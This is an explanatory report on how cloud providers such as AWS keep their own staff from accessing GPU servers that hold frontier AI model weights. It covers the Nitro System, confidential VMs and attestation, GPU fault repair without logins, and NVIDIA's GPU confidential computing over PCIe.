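# Locking cloud staff out of the GPU servers that run frontier AI models

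## Background: servers without operator logins, and what a GPU server contains

No operator access is a cloud server design that gives the provider's staff no way to log in or read customers' data. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, builds its servers this way and also calls the design "zero operator access". AWS developed it for general-purpose servers. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, also use cloud servers with eight or more graphics processors (GPUs), which do a model's arithmetic in parallel. These servers hold the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's involvement. Whether the design still keeps staff out of a GPU server depends on what the server contains and which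 parts the provider still controls.

### Why provider staff can ordinarily reach customer data

A cloud provider usually divides each physical server among several customers. A layer of software called the hypervisor runs beneath the customers' operating systems. It creates virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and keeps them apart. The customer's virtual machine is called the guest. The host is the physical server it runs on, together with the server's firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs each chip) and the provider's own programs. The guest's memory is stored in the host's memory chips, and the hypervisor controls who may read which part, so whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read the guest's memory.

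A conventional host runs a general-purpose operating system with a command line, a file system, device drivers and a network connection. Administrators log in through SSH (Secure Shell), the standard tool for typing commands on a distant machine. Those with the highest privileges can save a guest virtual machine's memory to a file or copy its disk, and so can an intruder who steals such an administrator's password.

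Encryption alone does not close this gap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the company that makes most of the GPUs in question, distinguishes data in motion across a network, data at rest on a disk and data in use. Encryption has long protected the first two, while data in use remained exposed. Inference, the running of a trained AI model to get an answer, consists largely of multiplying inputs by the model's weights, and the chip needs the unencrypted values to do it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, describes homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, as not yet mature enough for inference at the required scale and speed.

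Providers have mostly responded by limiting operators' access and recording it. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes the company's baseline, which gives each operator access only to the systems an assigned task requires, and only for as long as the task needs it. AWS logs any access to systems that hold customer data, monitors it for anomalies and audits it. These controls are sensible, but operators still have access. A log can expose misuse only after it has begun, and a careless grant of privileges can undo the limits. A design with no operator access removes the login instead.

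### How the Nitro System removes the login

All of AWS's modern rented servers run on the Nitro System. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three parts: the Nitro Cards, the Nitro Security Chip and the Nitro Hypervisor. The system splits the server into two domains. Customers' programs run on the main board, with its Intel, AMD or AWS-designed processors. Everything that communicates with the outside, including networking, storage and remote management, runs on the Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own chips and firmware. The cards share the main board's enclosure and power supply and connect to it through PCIe, the standard link between a server's processor and its GPUs, network cards and drives.

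Much of a conventional hypervisor's code does work that the cards take over, so the Nitro Hypervisor has little left to do. It starts and stops virtual machines on command, partitions memory and processor time, and assigns devices to guests. On servers with GPUs, it assigns those too, and the guest then uses the GPU directly. AWS left out the networking stack, general-purpose file systems, peripheral drivers and any shell (the program that accepts typed commands), so the hypervisor has nothing for SSH to connect to.

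Maintenance goes through one of the cards, the Nitro Controller, which is the only gateway between the server and the internal AWS services that launch, stop and monitor machines. These services use a fixed set of programming interfaces (APIs), and the Controller authenticates and logs every call. Each service has permission only for the operations its job requires. AWS states that none of these interfaces lets an operator reach customer data, whatever the operator's privileges. The keys that encrypt storage and network traffic exist in readable form only in the volatile memory of the Nitro Cards, where neither AWS staff nor the customer's code can reach them.

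The Security Chip gives the Controller control over the main board. When the server powers on, the chip holds the main processors in reset. The Controller first checks its own firmware stage by stage, starting from code fixed in the silicon. If it finds a change, it does not decrypt the data needed to continue, and the server drops out of service. Otherwise, it verifies the main board's firmware and then tells the Security Chip to let the processors start. On machines with a hypervisor, the Controller then supplies a signed copy of the hypervisor from its own encrypted drive, presenting it to the main board as a read-only boot disk.

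Many servers carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that controls power, firmware and remote management. The BMC is a much older way into a server, and the Security Chip acts as a firewall between it and the main processor. The chip also makes bare metal rental safer by blocking customers from rewriting firmware that the next customer will depend on. In a bare metal rental there is no hypervisor to do this, because the customer's operating system runs directly on the server.

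This design makes debugging less convenient for AWS because its engineers cannot debug a production server in place. When a subtle fault appears, they have to reproduce it on separate hardware built for debugging, at the customer's request and with the customer's help.

Although this design removes operator logins, customers must still trust AWS. AWS writes and signs the code on the cards and in the hypervisor, and it can replace both while guests keep running. The description above also comes from AWS, though outside reviews and mathematical proofs cover parts of it.

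### Hardware that shuts out the host's own software

A provider can also keep its staff out by running a guest in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region that the processor isolates so that the host's software cannot read or alter its contents. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an outsider watch the program run, and can produce signed proof of the code inside it.

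A confidential VM is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the VM's memory, so the hypervisor can start and stop the VM but can read only encrypted data from its memory. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The processor's encryption does not cover a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU.

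Attestation lets a remote party check which firmware and software a machine is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each piece of software it loads. The hardware signs a report of these hashes with a key that outsiders cannot extract, and the remote party compares them with the hashes it expects. Changing even one byte of the software changes its hash. Secure boot is a related local check that stops a machine from starting unapproved software, but it does not give anyone else a record of what started.

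Attestation is most useful when access to a key depends on it. A key management service (KMS) holds encryption keys and releases or uses them only under set conditions, which can include a valid attestation report. A developer can then keep its weights encrypted in ordinary storage and let only an approved machine decrypt them.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. For an ordinary Nitro guest, it includes the Nitro Hypervisor. A confidential VM does not rely on the hypervisor to keep its memory secret, but it depends more on the processor's maker. Vendors' language tends to hide this difference. AWS's *Confidential computing* uses the term "confidential computing" for the protection every Nitro guest gets by default. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for the field, reserves it for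 computation in a hardware-based TEE with attestation. The term can therefore describe either a server whose operator has no login or a server whose memory would stay unreadable even to an operator who had one.

### Inside an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells as a complete machine, is typical of current eight-GPU servers. It draws about 14.5 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's specification. Two Intel Xeon processors run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. They have their own 2 TB of memory, expandable to 4 TB, and connect to the GPUs over PCIe.

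Each of the eight B300 GPUs has 288 GB of very fast memory next to the chip. This memory holds the weights while the model runs. The GPUs also have a private network that uses NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU link. Two switch chips, called NVSwitches, connect all eight GPUs through NVLink, which carries 1.8 TB per second for each GPU, counting both directions.

Eight ConnectX-8 network cards, one per GPU, carry traffic to other servers at 800 gigabits per second each, roughly a ninth of the NVLink speed in one direction. The cards sit in the same tray as the GPUs and connect to them directly over PCIe, so data can travel from a GPU's memory to the network without passing through the main processors' memory. Weights could therefore leave the machine by this route as well as through the operating system. Two BlueField-3 data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors,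 handle the storage and management networks, much like Nitro Cards in an AWS server. Eight local drives add about 31 TB of space for cached files.

The BMC on the DGX B300 has its own network port and provides a remote keyboard, screen, mouse and storage, so someone using it can work as if they were at the machine with a disk. When fewer than three power supplies are working, only the BMC is available. Data-centre technicians can't do without these functions, but because of them, a design without operator logins has to deal with the BMC as well as the hypervisor.

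AWS rents out a server of this class as the P6-B300, with the Nitro System handling networking and storage. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists it in only one size, with all eight GPUs. Since a single customer takes all the GPUs, the hypervisor has less to do to keep customers apart, but it still has to separate the customer from the provider.

### How large the weights are

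The weights (also called parameters) of a two-trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB if each is stored in one byte. One server with eight 288 GB GPUs has 2,304 GB of GPU memory, so the model fits with about 300 GB to spare.

The real margin is narrower. AWS lists 2,144 GB for the same eight GPUs, and NVIDIA's product page gives 2.1 TB. Supermicro, which makes such servers, marks the 288 GB as physical memory in its *datasheet SuperCluster B300 2OU Systems*, which suggests that some of it is not available to programs. By AWS's figure, about 144 GB remains for users' requests in progress. Whether the model fits also depends on the number of bytes per parameter. The same model needs 4 TB at two bytes, which is too much, and 1 TB at half a byte, a format that these GPUs support.

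Two trillion parameters is a realistic size, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. Dividing a 2 TB model evenly across the eight GPUs puts about 250 GB of weights on each, so no GPU can produce an answer alone. NVLink carries the intermediate results that the GPUs constantly exchange. AWS says the large memory of the P6-B300 lets a big model stay inside one NVLink domain, the group of GPUs that NVLink joins, and spend less time on communication.

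### From one server to a rack

NVIDIA's NVL72 systems enlarge that domain from eight GPUs to a full rack of 72. In the GB200 version, each module combines two GPUs with one NVIDIA Grace CPU, and a dedicated link replaces PCIe between the CPU and the GPUs.

To the customer, though, the rack is several computers. AWS's *New Amazon EC2 P6e-GB200 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA Grace Blackwell GPUs* describes a product that connects several rented instances (AWS's word for guests and bare metal machines) through a dedicated GPU link. Each instance has four GPUs, so a full rack contains eighteen instances.

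| | Eight-GPU server (AWS P6-B300) | 72-GPU rack (AWS P6e-GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1 | 18 |
| GPUs per instance | 8 | 4 |
| GPU memory per instance | 2,144 GB | 740 GB |
| GPU memory in one NVLink domain | 2,144 GB | 13,320 GB |
| Extent of NVLink | Inside one server | Across the rack |

The 2 TB model fits easily in the rack, but it must be split across at least three instances, which exchange data over NVLink connections outside the individual servers. A security boundary around one server therefore covers only a fraction of the model on the rack, while on the P6-B300 it covers the whole model. Newer racks have the same number of GPUs but more memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs with 288 GB each, nearly 21 TB in total, and they behave as a single accelerator.

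### Who rents, and who holds the weights

Three parties have a stake in these servers. The developer is the AI company that owns the weights and rents the servers. The provider is the cloud company that owns and runs them. The end user sends in questions and documents and gets answers back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each party wants. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the end user wants to keep inputs and outputs secret, each without having to trust the other two parties. The provider wants to host the service while assuring both that it cannot see the developer's weights or the end user's data.

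How hard it is to lock out the cloud provider's staff depends on the rental arrangement. In the more familiar one, the developer rents virtual machines with GPUs and runs its own inference software on them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* documents such a service, in which Anthropic operates the software that runs its Claude models on AWS infrastructure, and AWS handles sign-in and billing. The developer administers the virtual machines, and the provider's staff are outsiders to them. Removing operator access to the host suits this case well, because the staff would otherwise get into the virtual machines through the host.

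Alternatively, the provider runs the inference service itself and holds the weights in its own account, as AWS does with Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps a dedicated deployment account for each model developer, which the developer cannot enter. Bedrock offers Claude and, since September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Amazon, 2026). Removing logins from the host is not enough in this arrangement, because the provider's own teams also run the guest and could log in to it like any customer administering a rented machine. AWS therefore removed logins from Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference engine, as well. AWS says that it installed no SSH, serial console or other interactive tool anywhere in Mantle, and that software updates need a verified signature before they can go into service.

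The change of arrangement also changes whose staff the promise covers. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* explains "zero operator access" as meaning that Anthropic's personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure. This reassures end users who worry about Anthropic, but it doesn't address a developer's concerns about AWS.

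## What counts as operator access on a GPU server

For a developer with weights on a GPU server, operator access includes every way someone at the provider could read the data, or change the server so as to read it later. "No operator access" has to rule out more than logins, because the staff who maintain servers also reset machines, collect error reports, install updates and replace parts.

### Six channels into a server

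The table lists the channels and what a design like AWS's Nitro System does to each. The control plane is the set of internal services that launch, stop and configure a provider's machines.

| Channel | What staff could do through it | Effect of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive login | Open a command line on the host and copy memory or files | Closed |
| Administrative interfaces | Start, stop, reset or query a machine with fixed commands | Narrowed to commands that return no customer data |
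| Crash dumps and telemetry | Collect memory contents, logs and measurements | Narrowed to defined metrics and logs |
| Firmware and software updates | Install code that reads customer data | Narrowed to signed code from an approved service |
| Control-plane changes | Reassign processors, memory and devices, or move a guest | Narrowed to authorised, logged operations |
| Physical handling | Remove, probe or swap hardware | Narrowed by site rules and encryption |

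Locking staff out removes only the login completely, along with the privileged emergency account that many companies keep for outages. The other five channels have to stay open in some form, because nobody can run a data centre without updates and repairs.

Limiting what administrative commands can return protects customer data. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori reports that the British security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design and affirmed seven statements about it, including that no administrative API can access customer content on the host. AWS also requires several people to approve sensitive operations, according to its page on operator access. Staff can still use the control plane to stop a guest or take a GPU out of service, which makes the server less available to the developer but does not reveal the weights.

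Telemetry needs closer attention because it exists to carry information out of the server. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never start a connection to the control plane. Instead, the control plane polls the Nitro Controller for metrics and logs through fixed APIs, and any attempt by the Controller to send data unprompted raises an alarm. This makes an unplanned leak easier to spot, but secrecy still depends on what the APIs return. A crash dump of a guest would contain customer data, so AWS's ban on reading guest memory rules it out. A dump of a Nitro Card's memory would also be dangerous, because the card holds the keys for storage and network traffic in readable form. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the servers that run Apple's larger AI models, similarly requires that collecting metrics and error logs not undermine users' privacy.

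NCC Group affirmed that hosts run only tested and signed software and receive updates through an authorised deployment service. No employee can put code on a host directly. This kind of signed build pipeline stops an engineer acting alone, but the company can still change what its servers do.

Limits on physical access depend most on procedure. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes guards, video surveillance, escorts for visitors and at least two rounds of two-factor authentication before staff reach the data-centre floor. Storage devices that held customer data stay under AWS's control until staff have erased or destroyed them to a US government standard, NIST 800-88. These protections rely on people following the rules, unlike a server that has no login for staff to use.

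The label also covers only some of a provider's services. AWS lists its key management service and its rented servers among its systems with zero operator access. For other internal systems that may hold customer data, it lets staff in to troubleshoot under additional controls and monitoring.

### Two promises under one name

A provider can promise that it designed its system with no means of operator access. That promise depends on the provider's own hardware, code and conduct. A provider can also promise to use cryptography, as in a confidential VM, so that its own host software can read only encrypted data, even if that software is hostile.

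AWS makes the design promise for every Nitro server. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists four layers that enforce it: the physical separation of the Nitro Cards, the absence of login software, contract terms, and authenticated, logged APIs. The list does not include encryption that protects data from the hypervisor.

The two promises are easy to confuse because AWS also says it protects customers from its own software. A post on the AWS Security Blog treats protection from the cloud operator and from the cloud's system software as a single dimension of confidential computing. Liguori credits the protection from system software to the small Nitro Hypervisor, which is itself AWS system software.

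AWS has since strengthened the design promise with a mathematical proof. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component of the hypervisor that alone controls access to guests' memory. AWS proved that this component protects each guest's data from unauthorised readers, assuming among other things that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The proof so far covers the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS launched the component on servers with its own Graviton5 processors, which neither the DGX B300 nor the GB200 racks use. The proof also applies only to a particular piece of AWS code, and AWS decides which code its hosts run.

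Memory encryption does not always cryptographically lock out the operator either. According to AWS's confidential computing page, the company's newer processors always encrypt guest memory, and guests using AMD's SEV-SNP get their own key. Encryption with one key for the whole machine protects the data on a memory module removed from the server, but it does not stop the hypervisor from reading guest memory, because the processor decrypts whatever the hypervisor reads.

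A provider can make both promises at once. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes running its service on Google's servers with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. Apple keeps its rule against privileged access to running machines, and the encryption adds protection against the host's software.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a provider signs a hypervisor update that copies guests' memory. If the customer has only the provider's promise about its design, nothing stops the update, because the signature is valid and AWS can replace a hypervisor while guests keep running. A single rogue engineer would struggle to get this far, but someone who controls the signing process would not, and neither would a company acting on a government's order. AWS says its interfaces protect data even from coerced disclosure. That is plausible for today's interfaces, since staff cannot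 hand over data that no command returns, but it is much less convincing if the government orders AWS to write a new command.

If the guest's memory is encrypted, a malicious hypervisor could shut the guest down but could copy only encrypted data. However, a flaw or hidden change in an update to the firmware that enforces the encryption could undo this protection. Attestation lets a developer withhold the decryption key from a machine whose firmware has changed.

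**A GPU memory dump taken for diagnosis.** An engineer investigating a stalled GPU might want a copy of its memory, which in the two-trillion-parameter example holds about 250 GB of weights. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that can already take such a copy for a harmless reason, to restart inference software from a saved snapshot. The system pauses work on the GPU, copies the GPU's remaining memory into the server's main memory and writes the snapshot to storage. An optional service keeps the weights in a separate process and leaves them out of the snapshot.

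Under the design promise, the host has no command for taking such a dump, and the customer has to trust that nobody will add one. Under the cryptographic promise, a dump taken by host software would be unreadable. Encryption against the host doesn't protect against a dump taken inside the guest, where the weights must be readable for the model to run. A dump taken there is harmless if the developer runs the guest and keeps the file. On a service like Bedrock, the weights are safe only if the provider's staff are locked out of the guest too.

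A failed GPU module sent to the manufacturer for repair should no longer hold any weights, because GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The module still holds its firmware and any permanently stored error records. The server's local drives are a greater worry because they may hold cached weight files, but the Nitro Cards encrypt those drives and keep the keys only in volatile memory. AWS's rules on erasing media mention storage devices but not GPU modules.

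Repairs of this kind are routine. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2–5% of hardware fails each month and that many of these failures need vendor repair. The module that comes back is the harder problem, because it is installed where it can read the weights directly. The design promise leaves the provider to inspect it. With GPU confidential computing, the module can also sign a report of its identity and firmware, but the signature cannot rule out a probe attached to the board.

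### Why GPUs strain the design

AWS can tolerate debugging faults on separate hardware as long as such faults are rare, but GPUs fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring Meta training job with about 32,000 GPUs. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory was the largest single cause at 22.9%, followed by PCIe devices, a category that includes GPUs and drives, at 18.0%.

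Larger jobs stop more often, because the GPUs work in step and one failure can halt them all. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 30 minutes. Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on NVIDIA's H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100s had more than twice as much memory.

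Some faults are also very hard to diagnose from outside. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to this cause during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in 2024. In the newer 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical problems to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to values above ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held them and tested it.

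That investigation required looking at the weights, which Meta's engineers could do freely because Meta owned both the model and the servers. On a rented server with no operator access, the developer has to look at the weights itself and tell the provider which machine to test.

GPUs also have their own diagnostics. NVIDIA's drivers report faults as numbered codes called XIDs, the DCGM tool tracks temperatures and memory errors, and performance counters record how the chip spends its time. When a guest uses the GPU directly, the developer can run these tools inside the guest. But the provider still needs enough of their output to know which part to replace, and it tends to need more over time. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a training platform that gathers driver logs, operating-system logs and counters from the accelerators, PCIe and the network. Its operators can add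 new measurements to a running system by editing a short configuration file. This is very useful for tracking down unfamiliar faults, but it also lets staff widen the telemetry channel at will. To exclude its operators, a provider would have to review and sign each new measurement as it does a software update.

Finding a bad server usually takes little data. Meta's diagnostic tool collects traces from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and typically stores less than 1 MB per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 deliberate failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of them. The traces record which GPUs are waiting for which others, and the tool does not need the contents of GPU memory.

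### Repair without a login

Most failures during inference need no hardware repair. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues tracked an NVIDIA cluster with 783 B200 GPUs and 135 smaller ones for 18 weeks. The programs serving the models restarted 5,762 times, or about 46 times a day. By conservative criteria, 4,443 of these restarts left the GPUs intact, and the rest were ambiguous. Only three recorded incidents required a GPU reset. A developer renting a virtual machine can restart these programs without involving the provider.

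The share of failures that a restart resolves varies more in training. *Leto* cites figures from ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes could resolve 73%. The remaining failures need a reset, a reboot or a new part.

Software can carry out most of that sequence. NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview* describes a system that runs on all the large American clouds, in clusters of up to about 40,000 GPUs. When it detects a fault, it cordons the server, or node, by marking it as unavailable for new work. It then drains the node by moving or ending its jobs, and resets the GPU or reboots the machine through the cloud provider's API. A reset takes seconds, compared with minutes for a reboot, and leaves the other GPUs running. If a part needs replacing, the system passes the request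 to whatever repair service the operator uses, according to NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation*. The system can also collect system and GPU logs and driver information before the repair, but this is off by default.

The handover to the provider can be automatic too. Microsoft's SIGMA team connected its platform to the internal systems of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When the platform finds a hardware fault it cannot correct, it opens a repair ticket with diagnostic data. Azure's software takes the physical host out of service and starts the repair, and the team's virtual machine moves to a healthy host, which the platform tests before giving it any work. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures the platform recovered from without human help rose from 43% to 98%. A person may still examine the broken host, but only after the team's virtual machine has left it.

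Developers renting from outside providers report similar results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, covers 99 failures during a large reinforcement learning run, 89 of which resolved automatically. Automatic recovery failed in two cases and staff had to step in, another seven recoveries were interrupted, and one record was unclear. Reflection's repairs range from a reboot to a power cycle or a handover to the vendor, and a repaired server must pass a test of two hours or more before returning to service. Some of the manual work during the run was stopping a program that kept crashing or marking a server as faulty, which a developer can do without access to the host.

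AWS's hosts have the basic commands for this kind of repair. The Nitro Hypervisor handles recovery from hardware errors in the GPUs it assigns to guests. On bare metal servers, the Nitro Controller can reset the main board through a private connection to the BMC. Results from the fleets above show that routine repair can be done without host logins. But none of those fleets forbade logins as AWS does, so their results are weaker evidence about the rare faults that automation can't fix.

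### AWS's claims for accelerators and for Mantle

In April 2024, AWS explicitly extended its claim to AI hardware, saying that no Amazon employee has any mechanism to access data that customers send to a machine learning accelerator or GPU (AWS 2024). The post listed AWS's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and four families of GPU servers (P4, P5, G5 and G6). AWS's current confidential computing page makes the same claim without listing models, so it also covers newer servers such as the P6-B300. The claim covers a developer's model weights because the developer sends them to the GPU on the server it rents.

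AWS is again making a promise about design. It says that no mechanism for operator access exists, but does not claim that encryption hides the GPU's memory from the hypervisor. NCC Group's review adds limited support here, because the seven statements it affirmed concern hosts, storage, networks and administrative APIs, and none mentions accelerators.

Mantle, the Bedrock inference engine that AWS announced in December 2025, extends the promise from the host to the guest. According to AWS's Artificial Intelligence blog, the design removes any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data. Every model on Bedrock now runs on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. The method is similar to the one in AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*, which advises customers to lock their own administrators out of a guest by removing interactive access, making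 storage read-only and allowing only authorised, logged API calls. NitroTPM, AWS's security module for virtual machines, attests to Mantle's configuration.

The wording covers prompts more clearly than weights. AWS's post on Mantle gives "inference prompts or completions" as examples of protected customer data. It mentions weights only in a sentence about attestation, which says that signed measurements back the services handling them. Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* also describes the promise as covering inputs and outputs. On Bedrock, the customer is normally the company sending the prompts, while the weights of a model like Claude belong to its developer, so "customer data" does not obviously include them. AWS's *Exploring the benefits of artificial intelligence while maintaining digital sovereignty*, however, counts custom models as customer data, such as a model the customer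 has fine-tuned.

Even for prompts, the promise covers only access by AWS operators, not the handling of data that a customer agrees to have retained. Securosis (2026) criticised AWS over the data retention terms attached to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock, arguing that they undermined the service's neutrality between customers and model developers.

Wilson comes closest to an explicit commitment on weights, saying that inference must happen without exposing inputs or model weights to operators. However, Wilson presents this as a challenge that AI poses for the Nitro System in general and does not mention Mantle. A developer can reasonably conclude that staff who cannot sign in to Mantle cannot copy weights from it by hand. But that conclusion covers only the inference engine, and the weights have to reach it from storage in an account that AWS controls.

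## The boundary between processor and GPU

Once the weights reach a server, they still have to travel from its main processors to its GPUs. On an eight-GPU server, weights, prompts, commands and results all travel between the two over PCIe. A provider that has removed operator logins still controls the hypervisor and owns the circuit board that carries the PCIe link.

### What crosses PCIe during inference

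The inference software has to copy the weights to the GPUs before it can answer requests. For the two-trillion-parameter model, that means copying 2 TB. The weights cross the boundary again whenever the software restarts and reloads the model, so an eavesdropper who misses the first copy will probably get another chance.

Prompts are tiny by comparison. They cross to the GPU as tokens, the numbered fragments of text a language model works with. At four bytes each, 8,192 tokens take up about 33 KB. The answer comes back one token at a time.

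The GPU also needs instructions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from IBM Research and Ohio State University, lists what has to cross the boundary besides data, including the programs the GPU runs, the arguments for each run, the settings that divide up the work, and the queues of pending commands. These can reveal how a model works, and someone who could alter them might be able to redirect data to memory that the host can read.

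An attacker could read the traffic between the host and the GPU through the host's software or with a device on the wire. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that PCIe analysers are common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips. An analyser sits between the host and the GPU and records everything that passes. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reconstructed AI models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic.

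### Plain passthrough

In passthrough, the hypervisor gives one guest exclusive use of a physical GPU, and NVIDIA's driver controls the GPU from inside that guest. The GPU fetches and returns data through direct memory access (DMA), reading and writing the server's main memory without involving the processor in each transfer.

A GPU with unrestricted direct memory access (DMA) could read every customer's memory. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks the addresses devices use, prevents this by blocking the GPU's requests for memory that doesn't belong to its guest. The hypervisor sets which memory the IOMMU lets the GPU access, so the IOMMU protects customers from each other but not from the hypervisor.

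The processor can also access the GPU. Every PCIe device has base address registers (BARs), which define windows through which the processor can read and write the device. According to Gu and colleagues, administrators on an ordinary host can use these windows to read and change the GPU's control registers and memory.

With plain passthrough, host software could copy the weights from the guest's main memory on their way to the GPU, or from GPU memory afterwards. Anyone with an analyser on the link between the processor and the GPU could also copy them, because the traffic is unencrypted. On AWS's Nitro servers, protection against the host's software depends on AWS's promise about how the system is designed.

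### How GPU confidential computing works

NVIDIA designed GPU confidential computing for a host that may be hostile. Its threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an attacker who can control the hypervisor and the BMC, rewrite the GPU's firmware, move the GPU between guests or unplug it. Maintenance staff do many of these things for legitimate reasons, so the model fits the problem of operator access well. The model excludes denial of service because whoever runs the host can always turn it off.

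The GPU needs a confidential VM on a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The weights are readable in the VM's memory before they go to the GPU, so a host that could read that memory could copy them without attacking the link between processor and GPU.

The host turns on confidential computing with a command sent over PCIe or through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), then resets the GPU. According to NVIDIA, after the reset the GPU's firmware erases the GPU's state and memory and sets up a hardware firewall before enabling PCIe. Because the provider controls this setting, the developer needs the GPU's signed report to confirm that confidential computing is on.

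**Secure boot.** Several small processors manage a GPU, and each runs firmware that could be malicious. On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts first, unless the board has an external security chip, which starts before it. The GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources, starts next, followed by SEC2, a processor for security tasks. At each stage, the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it.

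Some of this firmware comes with the driver, which places it in memory that the host can read and change. Because of the signature check, a host that alters the firmware can stop the GPU from starting but can't get its own code to run.

**Key exchange.** The driver in the confidential VM then performs a Diffie–Hellman exchange with the GSP, in which the two send each other public values and compute the same secret from them. The host carries these messages but cannot work out the secret. The VM also has to check the GPU's identity certificate, because otherwise the host could impersonate the GPU.

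The driver and the GPU use this secret to derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100, 32 of which belong to the copy engines, the units that move large amounts of data in and out of GPU memory.

**The bounce buffer.** A confidential VM keeps most of its memory private, and the processor blocks devices from reaching it. The guest can mark some pages as shared, but the host can read those too. The driver therefore uses shared pages as a bounce buffer, a staging area that holds only encrypted data. A block of weights goes through four steps:

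1. The driver encrypts the block inside the guest's private memory.
2. It copies the encrypted block to the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the block over PCIe.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the block and decrypts it into protected GPU memory.

Results take the same route in reverse. The encryption method, AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, attaches a tag to each message that lets the receiver detect any changes made on the way. The sender and receiver also keep matching counters, and the encryption of each message depends on the current count. If the host records a valid message and sends it again, the receiver rejects it because its counter has already advanced.

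A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so long-running systems need new keys from time to time. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), Blackwell GPUs did not yet support changing keys during operation. Neither did the multi-GPU mode on the older Hopper chips, where an application would crash if it ran out of counter values. A crash is much better than a leak, but the developer then has to restart the virtual machine.

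The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a compute protected region, where it keeps weights and prompts unencrypted and works on them at full speed. Once a compute engine has used this region, the hardware blocks that engine from accessing any memory outside it. A copy engine can move data out, but it encrypts the data first. These rules prevent an ordinary GPU program from writing the weights to memory that the host can read.

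The GPU also uses firewalls to close the BAR windows that give the host access under plain passthrough. The host can no longer read protected memory or see most control registers through those windows.

Gu and colleagues measured the effect on an H100 by reading its entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time. Of about 4.2 million reads, roughly 333,000 (7.94%) returned a non-zero value with confidential computing off, compared with 1,042 with it on. Some registers have to stay visible so that the host can manage the GPU, but NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields contain, so outsiders cannot confirm that all of them are harmless.

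Other routes into the GPU also need closing. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU blocks every path from the BMC to customer data, so the BMC can read only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also turns off JTAG, a hardware debugging connection, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Providers therefore get less diagnostic data on a faulty GPU.

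Developers who need the counters can use a separate mode called CC-DevTools. NVIDIA's descriptions of it differ. According to NVIDIA's early post on the H100, this mode disables security protections, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption stays on and only the counters become available. Either way, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, so a developer who checks would detect a provider substituting it for the full mode.

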